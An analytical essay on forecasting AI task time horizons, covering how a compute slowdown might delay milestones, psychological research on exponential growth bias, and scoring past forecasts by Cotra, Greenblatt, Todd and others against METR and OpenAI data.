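The earlier *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared different models without holding algorithms constant. Ten times the compute was associated with a fivefold longer horizon, or 3.2-fold among four GPT models. Release date predicted the horizon better than compute did, perhaps because compute matters less than it seems or because the sample contained mostly leading models. One commenter pointed out that the reasoning models sat above a line drawn through the older GPT models, as expected, since reinforcement learning should raise the horizon above what pretraining compute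 alone predicts.

None of this tests step 3, which produces most of the delay. Compute, research staff and the horizon all grew steadily over the same years, so we can't tell from the history which of the inputs drove algorithmic progress. The test on Llama and Qwen doesn't help either, because it holds algorithms fixed.

Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, is much less certain, with a confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

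### When compute growth halves

Using their figures, suppose γ is 0.454, compute grows fourfold a year (0.60 OOMs) and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year (0.54 OOMs). The horizon would grow by 0.454 × (0.60 + 0.54) = 0.52 OOMs a year, doubling every 6.9 months. This matches METR's seven-month doubling time largely by construction, because the 3.5 comes from the growth that compute doesn't explain.

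Halving the growth of compute brings it to 0.30 OOMs, or twofold, a year. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, it also halves, to 0.27 OOMs a year. Otherwise it stays at 0.54.

| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Horizon growth (OOMs a year) | Doubling time (months) | Tenfold time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.52 | 6.9 | 23 |
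| Algorithms tied to compute | 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 0.26 | 13.9 | 46 |
| Algorithms independent | 2-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.38 | 9.4 | 31 |

The gap between tenfold milestones lengthens from 23 months to 46 in one case and 31 in the other. Milestone dates also depend on when the slowdown begins. The next table assumes a horizon of 10 hours today and a slowdown that begins after two years.

| Horizon | No slowdown | Algorithms independent | Algorithms tied to compute |
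|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 23 months | 23 months | 23 months |
| 1,000 hours | 46 months | 54 months | 68 months |
| 10,000 hours | 69 months | 85 months | 114 months |

The first milestone arrives just before the slowdown, so its date doesn't change. The third is almost four years late if algorithms depend on compute, and 16 months late if they don't.

### Whether AI labour can replace missing compute

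Joel Becker, the third member of the team, has since become less worried about the delays. In *Straight lines on graphs*, written as joelbkr, Becker says capabilities are advancing so fast that remarkable milestones will probably arrive before a compute slowdown has much effect. The example above supports this reasoning. If the horizon kept growing at METR's latest rate, about tenfold a year, it would reach 1,000 hours in two years, and the slowdown would delay only the third milestone.

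Becker also gives two reasons why the model might underestimate progress. Some algorithmic progress may not need much compute, and AI systems may do so much of the research that their labour more than makes up for the shortage of chips. Step 3 leaves out labour, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware.

In the worked example, algorithms would have to improve 7-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold to cancel the halving of compute growth. In the version of the model with researchers, that would require research labour to grow about 6.7-fold a year, up from 1.6-fold. No company can hire at that rate, but AI labour might grow that fast, since the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling 13-fold a year.

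This version's weak point is that it lets labour replace experiments without limit. If a researcher, human or AI, needs a certain amount of compute to test each idea, extra researchers will soon be waiting for chips. AI researchers also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far thinking can replace testing, and data from a period when compute and staff grew together provide little evidence on that.

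Anthropic's recent record is the best evidence so far that algorithmic progress can speed up by itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration there, and Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains supports this. If progress could only follow compute, capability could not have started growing almost twice as fast while compute kept growing at the same rate. But METR's statement covers only training compute, and the model also includes experiments, so a surge in experimental compute could still reconcile the model with the acceleration. The redactions in METR's report make that hard to check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying it has seen no evidence that experimental compute or anything else will be a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though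 its view changed several times and it is not confident.

A conversion fitted to METR's software tasks may not carry over to other work. Becker thinks pretraining improves a model at nearly everything, while later training improves it at the subjects a company chooses, so far mainly software engineering and AI research. Becker's starting guess is still that other skills improve at a similar pace from a lower level. If so, a field where horizons are a tenth as long lags by the time horizons take to grow tenfold, which is 23 months at the old rate in the example. If compute growth halved and algorithmic progress slowed with it, the same field would be 46 months behind.

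## Checking one's intuition against experiments on exponential growth

If AI time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a horizon of 10 hours becomes 1,000 hours in two years. Many people's first reaction is that this must be too high. They may have good reasons to doubt that the trend will last, but part of the reaction is probably exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when extrapolating by eye or intuition. Psychologists have studied the bias since the 1970s, and their experiments help a forecaster judge how far to trust a gut estimate and how to get a better one.

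### The pond and the number series

A French children's riddle describes a water weed that doubles its area every day and covers a whole pond on day 30, and asks when it covered half. The answer is day 29, one doubling earlier, though day 15 is a tempting guess. The weed covers only about 0.1% of the pond on day 20 and 3% on day 25, so the owner sees little to worry about for most of the month. A pond four times as large would fill only two days later. Similarly, if training compute grows fivefold a year, a ceiling ten times higher than expected postpones the end of the trend by only 17 months.

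In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), participants saw series of five numbers, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, presented as yearly readings, and had to estimate a later one. Each number in this example is about 2.7 times the one before, so the series reaches about 22,000 after another five years. Hamann (2022) recounts in *On getting it right by being wrong* that 90% of participants gave less than half the right value.

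The answers fit a simple model. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

α × e^(βb)

Here α is 1 or slightly more, and β is usually below 0.2. A person with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would continue the series above at 22% a year instead of 172%, and expect a value of about 400 instead of 22,000. People therefore seem to know to multiply, but they use far too small a multiplier.

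Hamann's subtitle calls the experiment flawed, although other authors had cited it at least 320 times by January 2022. One weakness is that five numbers don't determine a rule. In 1977 another psychologist, G. V. Jones, suggested that people might be fitting the simplest polynomial (a sum of powers of time). The polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches about 2,600 four years later, when the exponential curve reaches 8,100. People who gave low answers might therefore have been reading the numbers sensibly.

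If Jones was right, showing people more numbers from the same series should have raised their estimates, because a polynomial through more points climbs faster. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* by showing 128 psychology students at Leiden the same rise as three, five or seven numbers, with 20 seconds for each problem. Instead, students who saw three numbers gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven.

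Wagenaar and Timmers think that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when more numbers cover the same growth. The students who saw only three numbers were no more sensitive to the growth rate than the others, but they were more willing to name a large number. Adding every minor release between two records to a chart of AI progress may likewise make the same growth look slower.

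*The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), by the same two researchers, reports three experiments on the riddle itself that showed growth directly instead of in numbers. People still underestimated it, and they again did worse when they saw more stages of it.

In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar considerably reduced the bias by presenting a decreasing series, and about a quarter of the participants who worked from numbers extrapolated correctly. Participants also did better with tables than with graphs. A forecaster may therefore find it easier to judge AI prices as a falling cost per answer than as a rising number of answers per dollar.

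### Money, and how sure people are

Economists found the same bias in how people think about loans and savings. In McKenzie and Liersch's *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years and so grossly underestimated the final balance. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Stango and Zinman measured the bias in American households using survey questions from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people how much they would repay in total, over 12 monthly instalments, on a $1,000 purchase, and then what interest rate that implied.

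Suppose someone answers that a $1,000 loan repaid in monthly instalments over a year takes $1,200 in total to repay. The interest rate is about 35% a year, not the tempting 20%, because the borrower owes only about half of the $1,000 on average. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less. This is a correlation, and the question tests understanding of instalments as much as a sense of growth.

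A cleaner measure comes from a laboratory experiment. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, asked 96 students 32 questions about growing investments and described each student's answers by a number α:

perceived value of $1 after T periods = (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) × i × T

Here *i* is the growth rate per period. A person with α = 0 expects linear growth, and a person with α = 1 makes no systematic error. The students who worked without aids averaged 0.65. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, by the same economists, found that about a third of people in a sample representative of the US population were fully biased, with α at or near 0.

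The two models give very different corrections. If a quantity grows fivefold a year for three years, it increases 125-fold. Someone with an α of 0.65 in the investment model would expect about a 51-fold increase, while someone with a β of 0.2 in Wagenaar and Sagaria's model would expect a 2.6-fold increase. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap. Participants answering the investment questions were told the growth rate, had no time limit and were paid for accuracy, while those shown number series had to infer the rate, sometimes in seconds. Forecasters therefore have no standard factor for scaling up a gut estimate.

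People are also much too sure of their answers. Levy and Tasoff paid up to $25 for an accurate answer, and students working unaided would have earned about $11 on average. Buying the correct answer was therefore worth almost $14 to them, but they offered less than $6. By this measure 86% of the students were overconfident, and those with the strongest bias tended to be the most overconfident. This seems to conflict with Stango and Zinman's finding that more biased households use financial advice more. But the students were buying answers to single questions, and a household may hire an adviser for many other reasons.

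People can misjudge exponential growth even after being taught about it. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, tested 76 German business students who had studied compound interest the year before. Without a calculator, the students thought they had a 37% chance of being within 10% of the right answer, but they were that close only 8% of the time.

With a calculator, their success rate on the simplest questions rose from 11% to 89%. On questions about saving a fixed sum every year, which combine many growth processes of different lengths, it was only 10%. Levy and Tasoff's students did not do significantly better with a spreadsheet. These tools help only if the user already knows what to calculate.

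### Asking when instead of how much

The most useful experiment for someone estimating the dates of milestones is in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020). It was run online in March 2020 with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. The students read about an imaginary country with 974 cases of a disease. Growth was described either as 26% a day or as a doubling every three days, which are almost the same rate. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million.

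| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |

The correct answer is ten doublings. A median of 15,000 is about four doublings and not far above the 8,600 that linear growth would give. A median of 256,000 is about eight doublings. The median answer to the question about time was correct with either description.

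Thirty days is also a natural guess for anyone who thinks in months, so the answers in the last two rows could have been accurate partly by luck. But the researchers repeated the questions with growth of 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days, at which the country takes about 80 days to reach a million cases. The median answers were 90 days for students who were given the percentage and 80 for those who were given the doubling time.

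Among the students who estimated case numbers, 83% of those given percentages and 91% of those given doubling times said afterwards that most other participants had guessed too low, yet most of them had guessed too low themselves. A forecaster who has read about exponential growth bias should therefore assume that it still affects their own estimates.

### Warnings and intermediate steps

Researchers also tried to correct the bias directly. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020 for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In the first, people guessed how many US coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the early days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 46%.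 Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, so people's attitudes to a subject may also affect their estimates.

In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that people tend to forget this. The warning reduced the bias but did not remove it. In the third, everyone knew the doubling time and estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half of them first estimated the number on four dates in between, three days apart. Their final estimates were on average 2.7 times as high as those of the other half.

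Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German politics students. The students read that the US had 25,000 cases on one date and 50,000 three days later, and estimated the number 15 days after the second date. The right answer is 1.6 million. One group also got a hint to double the number every three days, with spaces to write down the steps. Its average estimate was 2.4 times the other group's.

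The main result therefore held up, but Jäckle and Ettensperger think that 10% to 15% of the American participants did not read the questions properly or clicked at random. Random answers tended to be far too high, which distorted the averages.

These results seem to contradict the work of the 1970s, in which extrapolating year by year worked no better than making one large jump. The difference is probably that the later studies supplied the growth rate and matched the steps to it. A participant who knows that cases double every three days only has to double a number five times, whereas one who has to estimate the rate by intuition from a series, as Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did, will apply the same wrong multiplier at every step.

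### Linear and logarithmic charts

An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and people are good at judging and extending straight lines. *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?* (Ciccione and Dehaene, 2021) studied how people judge the trend in a cloud of points. *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues) asked thousands of people whether such clouds went up or down. These studies suggest that people can pick out a linear trend whatever their age and schooling. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends on scatterplots, and their extensions of linear trends were precise and nearly unbiased.

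Logarithmic charts improve forecasts in at least some conditions. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues gave 122 volunteers a short briefing on logarithmic axes, showed them the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics, and asked for the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest-growing epidemic, forecasts from logarithmic charts were close to the correct number, while those from linear charts were too low.

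For the three fastest-growing epidemics, the worst format by a clear margin was a linear chart with an axis running up to 10,000, which squashed the early growth against the bottom. Charts of AI progress often have the same fault, because the axis must be tall enough to fit one recent model, and this flattens everything before it.

Other studies found that people misread logarithmic charts. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the conflicting results by separating the task of reading a chart from that of predicting from it. The participants were 95 Lithuanian students of languages or computer science. All of them saw the same imaginary case data, but each saw it on only one kind of axis.

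| Task | Correct with a linear axis | Correct with a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value between two labels | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say which of two countries a third will follow | 60% | 96% |

The most common mistake in reading the charts was to treat the logarithmic axis as linear. The point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 is about 316, but many students said 500. The same mistake on a chart of time horizons would make someone read 3.2 hours as about 5. When asked to predict a future number of cases, students with the linear chart guessed too low and students with the logarithmic chart guessed too high.

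The difference between reading and predicting explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw logarithmic charts had more trouble with predictions as well, and another in which professional ecologists read linear axes more accurately.

The evidence on mathematical training also conflicts. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that it made no difference, while Ciccione and colleagues found that people who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less. In the Lithuanian experiment, computer scientists did no better than language students at first, but they learned more from two slides of explanation.

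Forecasters do well to extend the trend on a logarithmic chart and read the values from a table. If readers will see the chart, it should have labels between the powers of ten.

### Predict, count, compare

The experiments suggest a short routine for any trend with a known doubling time.

1. Look at the chart and write down a guess, with a range, before calculating anything. Someone who calculates first can no longer find out what their intuition would have said.
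2. Divide the period by the doubling time to get the number of doublings, and write out each one.
3. Work out how many doublings the guess contains, and what doubling time it implies.
4. Look for a reason why the trend should slow to that pace. If there isn't one, drop the guess.

A time horizon of 10 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's November 2026 update, reaches about 1,000 hours in two years. Two years is 24 / 3.6, or about 6.7, doublings, and the first six take the horizon to 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 hours in just under 22 months. To someone looking at a linear chart, on which the horizon has climbed from almost nothing to 10 hours, 40 hours might seem a bold guess for two years out.

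| Case | Horizon in two years | Doublings | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess by eye | 40 hours | 2 | 12 months |
| Doubling time becomes twice as long at once | About 100 hours | 3.3 | 7.2 months |
| Trend continues | About 1,000 hours | 6.7 | 3.6 months |

The guess of 40 hours is 25 times too low, but comparing doublings is more informative. The trend passes 40 hours after about seven months, rather than two years. For the guess to be right, the doubling time would have to more than triple immediately. In the harsher of the two slowdowns worked out for compute, it only doubled. A forecaster who expects a slowdown like that to start today should predict 100 hours.

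Counting doublings corrects errors in arithmetic, but it can't show whether the growth will continue. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth would go on "uninhibited", which nobody can guarantee for AI. The 2018 compute trend, extrapolated with correct arithmetic, was too high by a factor of nearly 4,000 within five years. A low guess may therefore reflect real knowledge about budgets, chips or the limits of a test, and in the fourth step the reader can state that knowledge as a reason.

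### What "ten times more every 18 months" leaves out

"Ten times more every 18 months" and "growth of 364% a year" describe the same trend. To work out when the quantity will be a thousand times larger, a reader given the percentage needs logarithms, while a reader given the interval can add 18 three times to get 54 months. Stating the interval turns a question about size into one about time, the change that helped most in Schonger and Sele's experiment. They tested doublings, however, and tenfold steps are harder to subdivide. Nine months into the 18-month interval, the quantity has grown about 3.2-fold, not fivefold.

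The phrase also sounds more like a law than the data justify. It omits the period the average covers and the spread around it, and it can hide a change in the rate. If the last three tenfold rises took 22, 18 and 14 months, the average is 18 months and the phrase is accurate, but the latest rise took only 14. If the pattern continued, the next would take 10, and a reader who planned on 18 would be eight months late.

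Changes in the rate matter because people judge them even worse than they judge growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked students how many cases the imaginary country would avoid in 30 days by slowing the disease's growth from 26% a day to 9%. The correct answer is about 985,000, but the median answer was 8,600 from students who heard percentages and 82,000 from those who heard doubling times. These answers were too low even by the students' own estimates of the fast and slow growth. When asked how much time the country would gain, the two groups gave median answers of 60 and 50 days, respectively, and the correct answer was 50.

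A forecaster can use the same device when a trend may change. Suppose the tenfold time doubles from 18 months to 36. Over six years the quantity would grow 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold, a difference few people can picture. "The next tenfold rise would take three years instead of one and a half" is much easier to judge. It is safest to list each recent interval with its dates and then forecast the next one, for example, "The last three tenfold rises took 22, 18 and 14 months, and we expect the next to take between 10 and 18."

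## Scoring past forecasts of AI progress

Someone who writes "the next tenfold rise will take between 10 and 18 months" can later find out whether they were right. Many forecasts about AI are too vague for that. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had to define the phrase in testable terms before he could explain his doubts in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

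### How to score an extrapolation

1. Fix the measure and the date in advance.
2. Record a median and a range. The outcome should fall between the 20th and 80th percentiles six times in ten.
3. Write down what a straight line through the past data gives for the same date, and which years the line covers. A forecaster's judgement adds something only if it beats the line over many forecasts.
4. When the date comes, measure each error in doublings. If the forecast was 20 hours, outcomes of 10 and 40 hours are both one doubling out.
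5. Score the range as well, using the interval score:

score = width of the range + (2 / *a*) × distance by which the outcome missed it

Both distances are in doublings, and *a* is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. For a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, *a* is 0.4, so each doubling outside the range adds five points. Lower scores are better. A vague range raises the score through the first term, and an overconfident one raises it through the second.

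### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and that pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

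The table shows the forecasts she would have made by extending three straight lines. Each line starts from Opus 4.5's 289-minute time horizon in November 2025 and uses a doubling time from METR's first task suite.

| Years the line covers | Doubling time (days) | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 | 20 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 26 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 62 hours |

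Her median was close to the two slower lines, and even her 80th percentile was well below the fastest.

By 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She distrusted the exact figure, but the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed the horizon would be more than 100 hours.

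The next table scores the January forecast against three possible outcomes. It also scores a much wider range, 10 to 100 hours, as if it had been forecast with the same 60% confidence.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Error of the 2019–2025 line | Error of Cotra's median | Error of the line since 2024 | Score of Cotra's range | Score of 10 to 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 0.6 low | 0.3 low | 1.0 high | 1.4 | 3.3 |
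| 60 hours | 1.6 low | 1.3 low | None | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 hours | 2.3 low | 2.1 low | 0.7 low | 8.0 | 3.3 |

Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months gives a time horizon of about 60 hours. By that estimate, Cotra's adjusted forecast was more accurate than the long-run trend, but the trend since 2024 was much more accurate than either.

It may never be possible to score the forecast properly, because METR no longer trusts measurements above 16 hours on the task suite Cotra had in mind, and its newer figures use different tasks. Cotra had expected METR to struggle to build long enough tasks. She also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful, since a team can split a month-long project into parts more easily than a one-hour debugging job. If AI systems can split up work too, a system that handles 80-hour tasks might handle much larger projects,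 and its time horizon would jump. One of her colleagues suggested measuring how long a team would need instead of one person.

### Greenblatt's review of 2025

At the start of 2025 Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year. Developers were scaling up reinforcement learning and getting much larger training runs to work, and the result might have been a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 arrived that month at 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. METR's long-run trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, gave about an hour and a half, which was only half a doubling too low. (Eight hours was a scenario Greenblatt took seriously, not his median.)

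Progress had still been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump. Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years.

That expectation now looks too slow. Extending it from GPT-5's result on METR's second suite gives a time horizon of about 7.5 hours in February 2026, when METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The wide interval around the 12-hour estimate includes 7.5, so this comparison is weak evidence, but METR's November doubling time of about 110 days also suggests faster growth than expected.

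Greenblatt had also given a 25% chance to an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, which he calculated would need a doubling every 96 days. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If it doubled every 110 days from there, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2028, a few months after the date in his forecast. One reader had asked at the time of the forecast whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single release.

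### Todd's scorecard

Fourteen months after Greenblatt's review, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a much wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

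| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (a coding test), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
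| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| AI solves an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's. Todd had given the mathematics problem a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

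Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated each percentage point on a test as an equal gain. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a gain as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as going from 10% to 12%.

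Todd's forecasts did well on the direction of change and less well on its size. The outcome fell inside the stated range for three of the five formal forecasts. If those were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. Todd also chose the questions, and several outcomes reflect the same surge in reasoning models.

Other forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey medians with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also right about RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. The only benchmark they clearly missed was Cybench, a hacking test, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. Respondents also underpredicted AI companies' revenue by about half,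 according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

That self-assessment scores a whole curve by its pace, the time the forecast allowed for a given amount of progress divided by the time it took. The curve published with *AI 2027* had the 80% horizon reaching four hours at the end of 2025, about nine months after its starting point. Models got there in April 2026, after about 13 months, a pace of roughly 0.7. The AI Futures Project's figure for 2025 is 0.66. But the published curve contained an error, and against the central *AI 2027* path of the project's April 2025 model the pace was 1.04. A forecast can therefore pass or fail depending on which version the scorer uses, which is a good reason to archive each version. For the scenario as a whole, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at about 0.65, and Todd cites a later range of 0.7 to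 0.9.

### Becker's straight lines

In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker (writing as joelbkr) says that most people who now extrapolate trends began as sceptics. He thinks they were persuaded by repeatedly seeing trend lines predict AI progress better than their own informal guesses, rather than by argument.

Becker offers this as a description, not as proof, and the cases above support only part of it. The line was more accurate than the fast scenario that Greenblatt had considered in 2025. Cotra and Todd both leaned towards a line, but their forecasts were wrong because they gave too much weight to the older, flatter one. Becker's rule doesn't specify which years to fit, and in January 2026 that choice changed the forecast from 20 hours to 62.

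Several well-known lines have also broken.

| Line | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Largest training runs double every 3.4 months (2012–2018) | Growth slowed sharply almost at once |
| Training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year (since 2010) | Held until at least autumn 2025 |
| Time horizon doubles every seven months (2019–2025) | Growth sped up to a doubling every 3.6 months |
| Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year | Held into 2026 |
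| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a large fall |

According to thezvi, the last line would have led a forecaster in late 2025 to expect almost no progress in pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the fall is delayed progress rather than a new trend. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If gw is right, someone who fitted a line to the fall alone would expect far too much progress.

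Looking only at famous trends makes trend lines seem more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 trends each have an 80% chance of lasting another year. After five years, about 33 are still straight, and those are the charts people still share. All of them have perfect records, but each still has a 20% chance of breaking in the next year. A reader of Becker's post quoted, as praise, Gordon Moore's remark that Moore's law had come to mean "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that looks straight on a logarithmic chart. A law defined that way can't fail, because it leaves out any trend that bends.

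Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are better evidence because they cover every possible starting year, though they too include only technologies that had clearly improved. Becker doubts the data behind METR's trend. He counts about 20 effective data points, too few to tell a real break from noise, and suspects that developers increasingly train models on the kinds of task METR measures. If so, the trend line is accurate for a shrinking range of work.

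### Naam's objection

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, makes the strongest case that trend lines mislead even when they hold. Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to find the length of real research task that their agents complete 80% of the time. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated METR's trend and others to very short timelines.

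Becker would expect a constant gap, which would only delay the milestones. A factor of 33 would delay them by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October.

OpenAI's published success rates seem at first to contradict him. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR's S-shaped curve can convert these rates into time horizons. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, each month's pair of rates determines one curve.

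| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 |

Both can be right, because the agents improved quickly at tasks they complete about half the time, while their reliability hardly improved. The curve became flatter, with its slope falling from 1.0 in March to 0.66 in October. The last row is uncertain because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than any in the data, and its match with Naam's 16 minutes may be partly luck. If the slope had been 0.66 in both months, the same success rates would imply that both horizons doubled every two and a half to three months.

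The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but at only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers gave them only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from 20% to 40%, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents did not improve. Changes in the mix can also hide improvement, because people hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for August to October by broad category, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. Tracking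 each category separately over time would remove much of this bias.

OpenAI's counting method adds more doubt. OpenAI said in its September report that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, that the charts left out uncertain outcomes, and that the human times were estimates. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had also needed human intervention. The November figures cover work that agents finished alone, but they come from one company over seven months, and two dates are too few to tell an exponential trend from any other rise.

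Part of Naam's gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and insiders can be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the 33-fold gap by ten leaves about 3.3, less than two doublings. Naam accepts the tenfold figure but says that the rest is still large. Uncertainty in METR's human times matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The exception is that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which only METR's unpublished data could settle.

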